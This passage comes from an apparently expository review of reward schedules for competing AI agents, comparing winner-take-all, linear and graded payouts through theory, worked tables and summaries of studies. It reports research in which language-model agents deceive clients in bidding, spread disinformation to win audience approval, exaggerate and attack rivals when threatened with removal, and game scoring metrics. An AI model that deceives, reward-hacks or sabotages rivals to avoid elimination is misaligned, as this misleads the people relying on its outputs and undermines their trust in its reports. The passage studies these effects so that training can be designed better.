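| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 contributes nothing, since the system would do equally well without it, but its winner-take-all reward still averages 0.8. In every row, the winner-take-all reward equals the agent's contribution plus the return its competitor loses because the agent is present.

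The general result follows from the fact that the system deploys exactly one answer. Let Ui be agent *i*'s expected reward under winner-take-all, and J the system's expected reward. Then J is the sum of all the agents' U, and so

∇Ui = ∇J − ∇(sum of the other agents' U),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to agent *i*'s own parameters. A winner-take-all update therefore follows the gradient of the agent's own expected reward. Its bias, the difference between this gradient and the system's, equals the return the agent takes from its competitors. If the router ignores the content of the answers, an agent can't affect its rivals' chances of selection, and the bias disappears.

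This could mislead training. Suppose agent 1 can write in a plain or a confident style, and the confident style makes it slightly less accurate but more likely to be selected. Agent 2 is right 70% of the time, and the router cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| | Plain style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the router picks agent 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that agent 1 is right | 60% | 50% |
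| System's expected reward | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Agent 1's contribution | −0.05 | −0.16 |
| Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reward of 1 for selection, right or wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Winner-take-all rewards favour the confident style, even though that style lowers the system's expected reward by 0.11. The incentive is stronger if agent 1 receives a fixed prize for being selected, even when its answer is wrong.

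Rewarding the rejected agent could help here, provided its reward depends on the deployed answer. Suppose the selected agent receives a share *s* of G and the other agent receives the rest. In this example, agent 1's expected reward is higher with the plain style when *s* is below about 68%. With an equal split, each agent's expected reward is half the system's, so their interests coincide completely. But a schedule that gives a fixed reward for each place in the router's ranking would be constant-sum, however many places it rewarded. Accuracy would then increase an agent's reward only as far as the router favoured accurate answers.

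### Why the right gradient can still be noisy

Shared reward avoids the bias, because each agent's average update follows the system's gradient. But it also gives an agent credit or blame for answers that other agents wrote. If a router chooses among nine agents at random, eight-ninths of an agent's rewards depend on another agent's answer. These effects cancel on average, but they make individual updates noisy.

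A contribution signal subtracts from the shared reward a baseline, such as what the system would have earned without the agent. If the baseline does not depend on the agent's own answer, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, so it can help only by reducing noise.

It is difficult to estimate what the system would have earned with an answer it did not deploy. Ben-Gal and Tong first predict each answer's reward, then correct the prediction whenever the router deploys that answer. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide the correction by the probability of deployment. If the router deploys an agent's answer only 2% of the time, this multiplies the correction by 50.

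They measured the noise in teams of three agents, each a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with its own additional weights, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. The table shows the mean squared size of an agent's update, relative to its size under shared reward on the same answers.

| Signal | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
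| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| First estimate of contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Revised signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact contribution is much less noisy than shared reward, but calculating it requires grading the rejected answers too. The first estimate became extremely noisy once the router learned to favour particular agents. The revised signal leaves out the division that caused that noise. It predicts whether an answer is right from how many other answers to the same problem agree with it.

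Lower noise did not lead to better results with three agents. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the revised signal, 3.4 with the first estimate and 4.6 with shared reward. The differences were not statistically clear.

### A test with nine agents

The advantage of contribution signals should grow with team size, because shared reward then depends more on the other agents' luck. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with teams of nine. Three agents were not trained, and the other six filled two roles, with three identical copies in each. Within each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all reward and one from an estimate of its contribution. The copies worked on the same problems in the same team, so a team's luck could not favour one signal.

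The table shows the average change in accuracy at the three learning rates in the main test. The learning rate sets the size of each update. A copy counted as collapsed if it finished more than 5 percentage points below its starting accuracy.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
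| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0, 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1, 0 of 10 |

The contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 direct comparisons, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30, which is weaker evidence (p = 0.071). Winner-take-all had the larger average gain at the middle learning rate, but the contribution signal tolerated larger updates. At still higher learning rates, all three signals lowered average accuracy.

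This test did not address the main theoretical objection to winner-take-all, which is its bias. The router picked answers at random, which removes the bias, so the three signals differed only in their noise. Ben-Gal and Tong found that winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight small systems for which they could calculate the gradients exactly, but they could not statistically detect the bias in their language-model agents. The bias is therefore proved and visible in small examples, but its practical importance for language models remains unknown.

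Contribution signals also apply to teams that work in sequence. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small agents that answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When success depended on agreeing on the right answer, estimating each agent's credit led to a final team reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for a multi-agent version of GRPO. Under another mixture of rewards, the GRPO version finished slightly ahead, although the error bars overlapped. *COSAC* learned faster under every mixture.

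### Training on what an audience prefers

In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments, an answer must be right to earn a reward, but when an audience selects the winner, the winner may only need to be appealing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models using audience selection. A model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news event. Another language model then played twenty people with different personas, who chose between the messages. The training kept the majority's choice and discarded the other message.

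This amounts to a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, regardless of whether the messages are true. The messages came from the same model, so no separate agents competed during training. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals in head-to-head contests and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of harm before and after training.

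| Task and harm | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. A second method, which also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, raised harm in the same nine cases. The relative increases can look large because some of the starting rates are low. For example, Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 139%, from 1.7% of messages to 4.0%.

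The link between winning and harm is less clear than the paper's headline figures suggest. El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with the simpler method and the rise from Llama trained with the second method. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after the simpler training, yet its win rate against the original model was only 50.1%. Some of the increase in harmful behavior may therefore come from fine-tuning on the model's own messages rather than from competition. Training on randomly chosen messages would test this, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals.

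The gains in appeal carried over to people. When participants were shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the one from a trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

El and Zou's audience had nobody to point out false claims. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a competitor does this. One copy of a model writes a solution, another criticises it, and a fixed judge decides between them. If the first copy receives a reward of *r*, the second receives 1 − r. As the title states, this training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score from the judge without doing the task well). Competing for a judge's approval therefore need not make agents less honest if a rival gains by exposing their errors. There were only two contestants, so the result gives no evidence about rewarding lower places.

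*Symphony-Coord* (2026), a system for assigning tasks to agents, uses something closer to a graded schedule. Several runs produce answers to a task, and a vote selects the winning answer. Each valid run earns a base reward, and those that match the winning answer earn a bonus. When the correct answer is available, the reward can also include a term for correctness. The bonus is limited because several agents may make the same mistake, and rewarding only agreement could train the system to prefer common but wrong answers.

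### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also adapt to selection without changing their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract. Each has a private description of its abilities, costs and limits, and a client sees only their claims. After a bidding session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its instructions. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares the claims with the private descriptions.

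Ying and colleagues tested six models on 50 bidding scenarios. The table shows results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Bids won before rewriting | Bids won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
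| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

A single rewrite made every model more successful and more deceptive, but deception was already common. Before any rewriting, between 84% and 94% of each model's sessions contained at least one false claim. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, also observed agents lying without permission in a game where they compete over resources.

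More frequent deception cannot by itself explain the extra wins. When Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed deception, agents that had not yet rewritten their instructions were deceptive in an average of 67% of turns but won only 7% of bids. When agents had rewritten their instructions without explicit permission to deceive, they were deceptive in 63% of turns and won 37% of bids. Their bids must have improved in some other way, perhaps because their claims became more persuasive or fitted the client's request better.

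Ying and colleagues also told some agents to aim for honesty when rewriting their instructions. These agents could still win, and Gemini won every bid. But about 40% of turns by Gemini and Kimi contained deception, and both made more false claims per session than agents without this guidance (more than 5, compared with about 3.7). Their success is therefore poor evidence that honest bidding can win.

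Strategies from deception-guided rewriting carried over better to new tasks. With these strategies, Qwen won in all nine unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 67% after honesty-guided rewriting. The difference is about three scenarios, so the result is suggestive at best. The same model served as client and auditor, and another client might have been harder to deceive.

Selection can change a population of agents even if none of them knows what is rewarded. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the market favoured some agents over others, and under one payment rule the agents came to use fewer tokens and answer less accurately, although nobody told them the rule or gave them feedback. Hiding the reward schedule from agents therefore cannot prevent such effects alone.

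### Telling agents that only one can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary debate with a competitive version that differed only in what the agents were told. In the ordinary debate, several models propose answers, read each other's proposals and revise their own over several rounds. In the competitive version, agents were also told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform, and that their first priority was to complete the task.

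The small group was Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4, and the large group added six more models, all from 2025. The agents worked on difficult search questions with known answers, open-ended research questions and short persuasive essays. A separate model scored each response for exaggerating its own merits, using inflammatory language, attacking rivals and flattering others. Ma and colleagues combine these four scores into an over-competition score. In another condition, after each round, a fair judge gave every agent public scores and advice based on the quality of its proposal.

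| | Ordinary debate, 4 agents | One winner, 4 agents | With fair judge | One winner, 10 agents | With fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Research: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Research: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
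| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

With four agents, the competitive prompt raised the over-competition score on research questions from 0.25 to 1.15 and lowered factuality from 0.28 to 0.10. The effects were smaller on search questions, which have a correct answer. Accuracy on those fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The share of essays that strayed from their topics rose from 15% to 81%, but straying became slightly less common on research questions.

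The over-competition score was lower with ten agents than with four on all three tasks, although the larger group also contained different models. This comparison cannot show how the effect of winner-take-all depends on the number of contestants, particularly because there was no ordinary debate with ten agents.

A fair judge reduced over-competition in every case and improved factuality on the open-ended tasks, but accuracy on the search questions fell by half or more, to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

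A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of quality led to more flattery. When the agents instead voted for the worst proposal, over-competition fell, but as eliminations continued, they increasingly gave rivals bad reviews to protect themselves. These votes let agents influence which rival loses, as attacks on the leader do in other free-for-all games.

### Separating the payoff from the wording

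The competitive prompt in *The Hunger Game Debate* introduces a single winner, zero-sum language and the threat of removal all at once, so any of the three could have caused the behaviour. The main comparison has no graded condition.

The wording of instructions alone can have a large effect on how often agents attack each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents faced running out of energy and could attack each other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default instructions but in 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. These percentages are consistent with five out of six trials and one out of six, so the samples may be very small. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked half the time under both versions, and the other five models tested never attacked.

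Telling agents about a payoff may also fail to produce the behaviour that would earn it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) told debating agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The instruction did not significantly reduce how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often. An agent trained on the same payoff might behave differently, because training would have reinforced the answers that earned it.

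The design of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) could separate the two influences. Four agents each decide how many of 20 tokens to put in a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every agent for each token contributed. One prompt describes the agents as teammates and another describes them as competitors, but the payoffs are identical.

The same approach could test reward schedules. A researcher could keep the wording neutral and tell four debating agents that their final places are worth 60, 0, 0 and 0 points, or 30, 20, 10 and 0, or 20, 20, 20 and 0. Separate trials could add zero-sum wording or the threat of removal to each schedule. If agents exaggerated and attacked each other equally under all three schedules with neutral wording, the single prize would be an unlikely cause of Ma and colleagues' results.

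### Eliminating the last and penalising false claims

Some studies use competition without a single winner. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places six agents in a small world where they gather resources for shared projects. Every ten turns, the agent that has contributed least is eliminated, leaving two after 40 turns. Each elimination resembles an all-but-last contest. As the paper points out, reducing a rival's contribution helps an agent survive just as much as increasing its own. Such a contest can therefore still give agents a reason to sabotage each other, even when their work benefits everyone.

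Harmful behaviour in a competition may also have little to do with the incentives. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post, could see each other's standings and lost points when a post was removed. The three agents with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful posts. Agents in the upper half of the standings chose the most harmful content 37.2% of the time and those in the lower half 37.8%, so trailing did not make agents noticeably more reckless. Agents were more likely to choose harmful content after a removal (63.3%) than after a round without one (34.5%). They seem to have responded poorly to the rewards, and changing the reward schedule might do little to improve their behaviour.

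*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) examines two changes to the incentive rules of a live arena with 22 agent seats. One of the pathologies is a discrepancy in how the platform implemented its reward rule. The platform's provider, who is also the study's first author, made the changes during normal development, so the study is not a controlled comparison of reward schedules.

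Designers can also penalize deception without changing what the winner receives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers may misrepresent their goods. With reputation scores alone, the level of deception was similar whether sellers faced high platform fees, financial distress, or a price war. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, brought deception close to zero under high fees or financial distress, but in a price war it was about as high as with reputation scores alone.

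## Choosing a schedule for what the designer wants

Rewarding agents by finishing place rewards only relative performance, but the designer usually cares about absolute performance too. One designer may run an agent many times and keep the best result. Another may deploy it once per customer and need a good average, or need to avoid disasters. Others only want to win a particular competition. These aims can call for different schedules even when the game and the agents are the same.

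### The best, middle and worst results

Nutz and Zhang work out the best schedule for several of these aims in their model of gambling contestants. They hold the total reward fixed and give last place nothing.

If the designer wants the highest expected best performance, winner-take-all is optimal unless the odds are so good that the model has no equilibrium. This is surprising when the odds are unfavourable, because winner-take-all makes agents bet for longer and lose more. The table uses the earlier example of four agents who start with 20 points and win each one-point bet with probability 47.5%.

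| | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final points | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| Expected best of four | 26.0 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| Chance of finishing below 5 points | 29% | 5% | 3% |

The average agent finishes almost four points lower under winner-take-all than under the linear schedule, but the best agent finishes two points higher because the wider spread of results outweighs the drop in the average.

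The last row matters to a risk-averse designer, for whom each extra point is worth less than the one before. Nutz and Zhang prove that when the odds are unfavourable and the aim is a good result from a typical agent, such a designer does better with a more equal schedule. It raises the average and makes very low results less likely, so the designer faces no trade-off and should choose all-but-last.

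Some designers care about a result further down the ranking. Nutz and Zhang give the example of an auction platform that earns a share of the second-highest bid. With fair odds, the optimal schedule for any such aim gives equal rewards to some number of top places and nothing to the rest. To raise the second-best result, the designer should reward the top two places. But with ten agents, the fifth-best result, which Nutz and Zhang use as the median, is highest when the top seven places receive equal rewards.

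To see why it helps to reward sixth and seventh place, suppose each agent's average performance is 1. Under the formula, a unit of reward adds 1.91 to the expected fifth-best performance if it goes to fifth place, but only 0.22 if it goes to first. The designer would like to give everything to fifth place, but a lower place can't receive more than a higher one. Splitting the unit equally among the top five adds the average of their contributions, 1.17. Including sixth place (1.72) and then seventh (1.27) raises that average, while including eighth (0.75) would lower it.

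| Places paid equally, of ten | Expected best | Expected fifth-best | Expected worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 5.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| First five | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.02 |
| First seven | 1.43 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| First nine | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

Each column of the table has its highest value in a different row, and no column has its highest value in the row for five rewarded places. The exact number of places matters little near the optimum, since rewarding six places instead of seven lowers the fifth-best result by only about 0.001. Winner-take-all would lower it much more.

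The number of paid places also depends on the odds. In one of Nutz and Zhang's examples with favourable odds, paying six of ten places gives the highest fifth-best result. In another, with five agents and unfavourable odds, the best schedule for the second-best result is (0.416, 0.416, 0.168, 0, 0), which pays the top two places equally and third place less. In a race model they also describe, players control how soon they are likely to finish, and a designer who wants the *k*-th finisher to arrive early should pay nothing below place *k*. Paying beyond the target place therefore suits contests in risk-taking, but may not suit contests in effort or speed.

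In self-play, the designer often keeps a single policy. If that policy has learned to play the equilibrium, the columns describe the best, fifth-best and worst of ten independent runs of it. This makes winner-take-all attractive when answers are easy to check and the designer can discard failures.

### Trained on one schedule, judged by another

A designer preparing agents for a competition could train them on the competition's own schedule, but they may learn too slowly from it. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two-player fighting games and found that the agents learned little from a reward for winning alone. They instead rewarded damage to the opponent, penalised damage received and added a bonus for winning, but judged the agents by win rate and rating. They chose this reward so that the agent more likely to win would also earn more on average, which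 requires a large enough bonus. With a small bonus, an agent that wins 55% of its fights narrowly and loses the rest heavily could earn less than its opponent.

In a free-for-all, the training and evaluation rewards can also disagree about lower places. Consider two agents with these invented results against the same field:

| | First | Second | Third | Last | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
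|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 34% | 14% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Agent B | 26% | 34% | 26% | 14% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Agent A is better under winner-take-all, and agent B is better under the other two schedules. If the designer selects checkpoints by average place but the competition counts wins, they will submit the wrong agent. The designer can just as easily make the reverse mistake. An agent trained only to win gains no reward by protecting second place once it can't win, so it loses reward in a competition that rewards several places.

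Ratings can introduce a mismatch that nobody intended. Under the Elo system, which Li and colleagues use, agent A's predicted chance of beating agent B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

After the match, A's rating changes by K · (result − p), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. A common way to extend this to four players is to treat each game as a set of two-player matches. An agent's rating then changes by K · (number of rivals beaten − number it was expected to beat). The linear schedule gives a fixed reward for each rival beaten, so an agent's rating rises exactly when its reward under that schedule is higher than expected.

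In the example, agent A beats 48% of its rivals and agent B beats 57%. Against a field rated 1500, A would settle at about 1486 and B at about 1551. A would be rated 65 points lower even though it comes first more often. To rate agents for a winner-take-all competition, the designer should record only who came first.

Shmakov and colleagues warn that win counts alone may not identify the agent that seems best overall. They also ranked the twelve agents in their Tron tournament with a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts head-to-head results from most to least decisive and skips any that would create a cycle. The three agents trained only against scripted opponents were the strongest group by finishing place, but ranked pairs put two of them at the top and the other eighth.

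The harm from a mismatch also depends on the rivals. Suppose agents in the fair-odds gambling model play the equilibrium for the schedule they trained on, and one then meets three agents trained on a different schedule.

| One agent trained on | Three rivals trained on | Games it wins | Share of rivals it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Linear | 29% | 40% |
| Linear | Winner-take-all | 25% | 60% |

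An agent facing three copies of itself would win 25% of games and beat 50% of its rivals. Compared with that baseline, the agent trained on linear rewards wins no less often when its rivals all gamble for first place, and it finishes higher on average. The agent trained on winner-take-all rewards wins slightly more often against cautious rivals but finishes much lower on average.

Knowing which rivals an agent will face can matter more than matching the reward schedule to the designer's goal. An agent trained directly against the three linear-reward agents could learn to choose between a performance of 0 and one of 2 with equal probability, and would win half its games.

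### Adding absolute performance to the reward

A designer who cares about absolute performance can reward it directly, alongside finishing place. In the gambling model with fair odds, adding a reward proportional to performance would not change which gambles agents choose, because every available gamble has the same average performance and so earns the same extra reward on average. The extra reward can discourage gambling only when bets lose something on average, or when the designer makes the reward fall more steeply for very low results.

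*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward in simulated two-car races. The agent acts as the race team, deciding on each lap how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres. A network trained earlier to minimise race time proposes these decisions. Fieni and colleagues froze it and trained a second network to adjust its proposals in response to the rival.

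The second network's reward on each lap is minus the number of seconds by which its car trails, so a car that is ahead receives a positive reward. Finishing first adds a bonus roughly as large as all the lap rewards combined. The game is constant-sum, because the two cars' gaps cancel and exactly one car receives the bonus unless they tie, although Fieni and colleagues describe it as non-zero-sum. The frozen network is the part of the system that promotes speed for its own sake.

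The size of the bonus determines which risks are worthwhile. Suppose a car leads by 5 seconds with ten laps left. It can hold this lead and win for certain, or try a strategy that puts it 25 seconds ahead with probability 0.8 and 15 seconds behind with probability 0.2. If these gaps apply to all ten laps, holding the lead earns 50 from the lap rewards and the risky strategy earns 170 on average. The risky strategy also reduces the expected bonus by a fifth, so the agent would risk a certain win to increase its margin whenever the bonus is below 600.

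Fieni and colleagues saved a copy of the learner whenever its Elo rating exceeded the best saved agent's by 10 points and at least 50 races had passed since the last copy. For each race, they drew an opponent at random from the highest-rated copies. Training converged within about 2,000 races.

Among the four best agents in the racing simulation, the strongest had a rating of 1970 and beat the other three, whose ratings were between 914 and 970. In one race it started half a second behind, changed tyres three laps before its rival to get past, and won by 12.8 seconds. Higher-rated agents also had faster race times, so beating rivals and finishing quickly hardly conflicted in this simulation. The cars affect each other only through the airflow behind the leading car, which leaves few ways to win by slowing a rival down.

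Fieni and colleagues chose the mixed reward because, they write, rewarding only the winner destabilises training and encourages the cars to interfere with each other. They do not report a comparison. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports results that favour a sparse competitive reward instead. In simulated head-to-head drone races, agents trained with that reward won 91% of their races on average against agents from three other training methods. Adding a competition reward to a dense reward, which gives frequent feedback on how the drone flies, often led to more defeats than the dense reward alone. The paper suggests that the two terms were hard to balance. Both studies involve two contestants, so they can inform the choice of whether to mix rank with performance, but not how much to reward second or third place in a larger field.

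### Starting graded and ending with winner-take-all

Linear rewards can give a clearer learning signal than winner-take-all, but they may train the wrong behaviour for a designer who wants wins. One possible compromise is to begin with linear rewards and gradually move towards winner-take-all:

reward = (1 − w) · linear reward + w · winner-take-all reward,

where *w* rises from 0 to 1 during training. With four agents, the total stays at 1 throughout. The table shows how often a gamble between first and last must succeed before an agent should give up a certain second place for it. The signal ratio measures how clearly the reward reflects a small gain in strength, in the earlier model where the ranking is built from the top.

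| Weight on winner-take-all | Chance of first needed to give up second | Signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.19 |

The threshold falls fastest at the start. Halfway through the transition, the agent already takes most of the gambles that winner-take-all would favour, and its signal ratio is still about 50% higher than at the end. A designer might therefore stop at a mixture if the remaining difference in behaviour doesn't matter.

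Lin and colleagues' experiments, which ranked programs written by one model, support giving extra reward to first place while still distinguishing the others, but they used a fixed schedule. Huynh and colleagues trained a Pommerman agent whose reward shifted from exploration to winning, and it did better when the shift followed its progress instead of a fixed timetable. This result suggests raising *w* as the agent passes tests of skill, although the experiment did not vary the rewards for lower places.

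A gradual change also has risks. By the end of the linear stage, an agent may choose safe moves so consistently that it rarely tries the gambles it now needs to learn. Its older opponents will have trained to protect their finishing places, so gambles that beat them may fail against rivals who play to win. A fair test would include one group trained on winner-take-all from the start for the same number of games, and another trained on the linear schedule throughout.

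### Prizes and gaming the metric

A contest can also reward the wrong kind of work. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models human contestants whose organiser sees only a measured score, which they can raise through creative or mechanistic effort. The organiser wants creative effort, which depends on the contestant's private ability. Mechanistic effort is routine work, such as trying many settings of a standard program. It is equally productive for everyone, and AI tools make it more productive.

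In a model by Qiu and colleagues, each contestant receives a prize by rank plus a benefit proportional to their score, such as a better reputation, while total effort reduces their payoff. Contestants manipulate performance if the contest leads them to do more routine work, but no more creative work, than they would without prizes. Qiu and colleagues find that only weaker contestants do this, and prove that more skewed prizes reduce the share of contestants who manipulate.

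This happens because routine work has diminishing returns. As prizes lead contestants to aim for higher scores, more routine work eventually adds less than creative work would, even for people of modest ability. For example, suppose a weak contestant's score is 2·ln(1 + b) + 0.5·ln(1 + a), where *b* is routine effort and *a* is creative effort. The table shows how to reach three assumed target scores with the least total effort.

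| | Target score | Routine effort | Creative effort | Manipulates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prizes | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 | – |
| Small prizes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Large prizes | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | No |

With large prizes, the contestant puts in some creative effort and so no longer counts as manipulating, but their routine effort also rises. The theorem therefore shows that fewer contestants rely on routine work alone, though total routine work may still increase.

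The definition of skewed prizes also limits how useful the theorem is to a designer. Qiu and colleagues call one schedule more skewed than another if every step between neighbouring places is at least as large. If both schedules give last place nothing, every prize in the more skewed one must also be at least as large, so two different schedules with the same total cannot be ranked by skew. Winner-take-all has steps of 1, 0 and 0, and the linear schedule has steps of 1/6 each, so neither is more skewed. The theorem is mainly about raising the stakes. With a fixed budget, it supports taking money from last place to widen the gaps above, but it gives no reason to prefer winner-take-all to linear rewards.

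This removes most of the apparent conflict with Fang, Noe and Strack's theorem that more unequal prizes discourage effort. Their theorem holds the total fixed and moves reward towards the top, whereas Qiu and colleagues increase the differences between places, so both results could hold in the same contest. The gambling results raise a separate concern. Qiu and colleagues' contestants choose their average score but not how much luck affects it. If contestants could submit something erratic that occasionally scores very well, rewarding only the winner would encourage them to do so, and the winning score would be a poor guide to quality.

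For trained agents, the most important assumption is probably that gaming the metric eventually stops raising the score. Tuning a program may soon reach its limit, but an agent that finds an error in the scoring code might raise its score indefinitely with almost no effort. Larger prizes would then only give it more reason to exploit the error. Similarly, in the model, once AI tools are productive enough, all contestants rely on routine work, whatever their ability, and the score no longer separates strong contestants from weak ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend redesigning the task so that creative work matters more.

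They also analysed about 1,350 programs from 28 machine-learning competitions held between 2010 and 2021. Expert contestants used a greater number of creative techniques than others did, but about as many routine ones after adjusting for the competition. This supports the distinction between creative and routine effort. They did not test whether the way prizes were divided changed either kind.

### A fair comparison of schedules

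A direct comparison would train several populations that differ only in their reward schedule. As in the test suggested for elimination games, the schedules should have the same total reward, give last place no reward and use the same time-out rule, and discounting should not favour any of them. The populations also need the same network, number of games and rule for choosing opponents. For ties, the designer can average the rewards for the places the agents tied for. Lin and colleagues similarly give tied programs their average rank, so that several identical solutions do not all get credit for the best place among them.

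Even when the totals match, the winner-take-all reward varies more than twice as much from game to game as the linear one. With the same learning rate, a simple policy gradient would therefore take much larger and noisier steps under winner-take-all. The researcher should either divide each schedule's advantages by their standard deviation or tune the learning rate separately for each schedule, with the same number of trials. Otherwise, the experiment might measure the effect of the learning rate rather than the schedule.

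Self-play results cannot show which population is stronger, because four copies of any policy each win a quarter of their games on average and earn the average reward, whatever schedule they trained on. The populations have to play against each other. Li and colleagues did something similar for five training methods in their fighting game. They used the same code and settings for the underlying learning rule, then pooled the top ten agents from each method and rated them together. However, the methods trained for very different lengths of time, from about 50 million steps to 700 million, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the method. A comparison of schedules should keep training time equal and report results at several points during training, in case one schedule only speeds up learning.

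With four seats, agents from two populations can be split one and three, two and two, or three and one. All three splits are necessary because an agent's results depend on who else is playing. In the fair-odds gambling model, an agent trained on winner-take-all wins 29% of games against three agents trained on linear rewards, 26% when two of each kind meet, and 25% when three of its kind face one linear-reward agent. A researcher who ran only the last comparison would conclude that the schedule made no difference to wins. Some groups should also include agents from outside the experiment, since a population may do well only against rivals that resemble it.

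The researcher should record every agent's finishing place in every game. They can then score the same games under any schedule and put the results in a table with a row for each training schedule and a column for each scoring schedule. If agents trained on linear rewards also win the most games, the clearer learning signal has probably outweighed the mismatch in objectives. Longer training would show whether the winner-take-all population catches up. If each population does best under its own schedule, the rewards have changed what the agents optimize for, and the designer should choose the schedule that matches their aim.

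Li and colleagues also trained a new agent against each frozen policy to look for weaknesses. The new agents beat every policy in at least 88% of fights on average, even those with high ratings. In a free-for-all, the researcher could train one new agent against three frozen copies and measure how far its win rate rises above 25%. Training two new agents together would also show whether a schedule leaves its population vulnerable to alliances.

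Each schedule needs several independent training runs. With about 600 games, the difference between a 29% and a 25% win rate equals two standard errors, but even thousands of games between two trained networks compare only two training runs. The researcher should treat each run as one observation and check whether results differ more between schedules than between runs on the same schedule.
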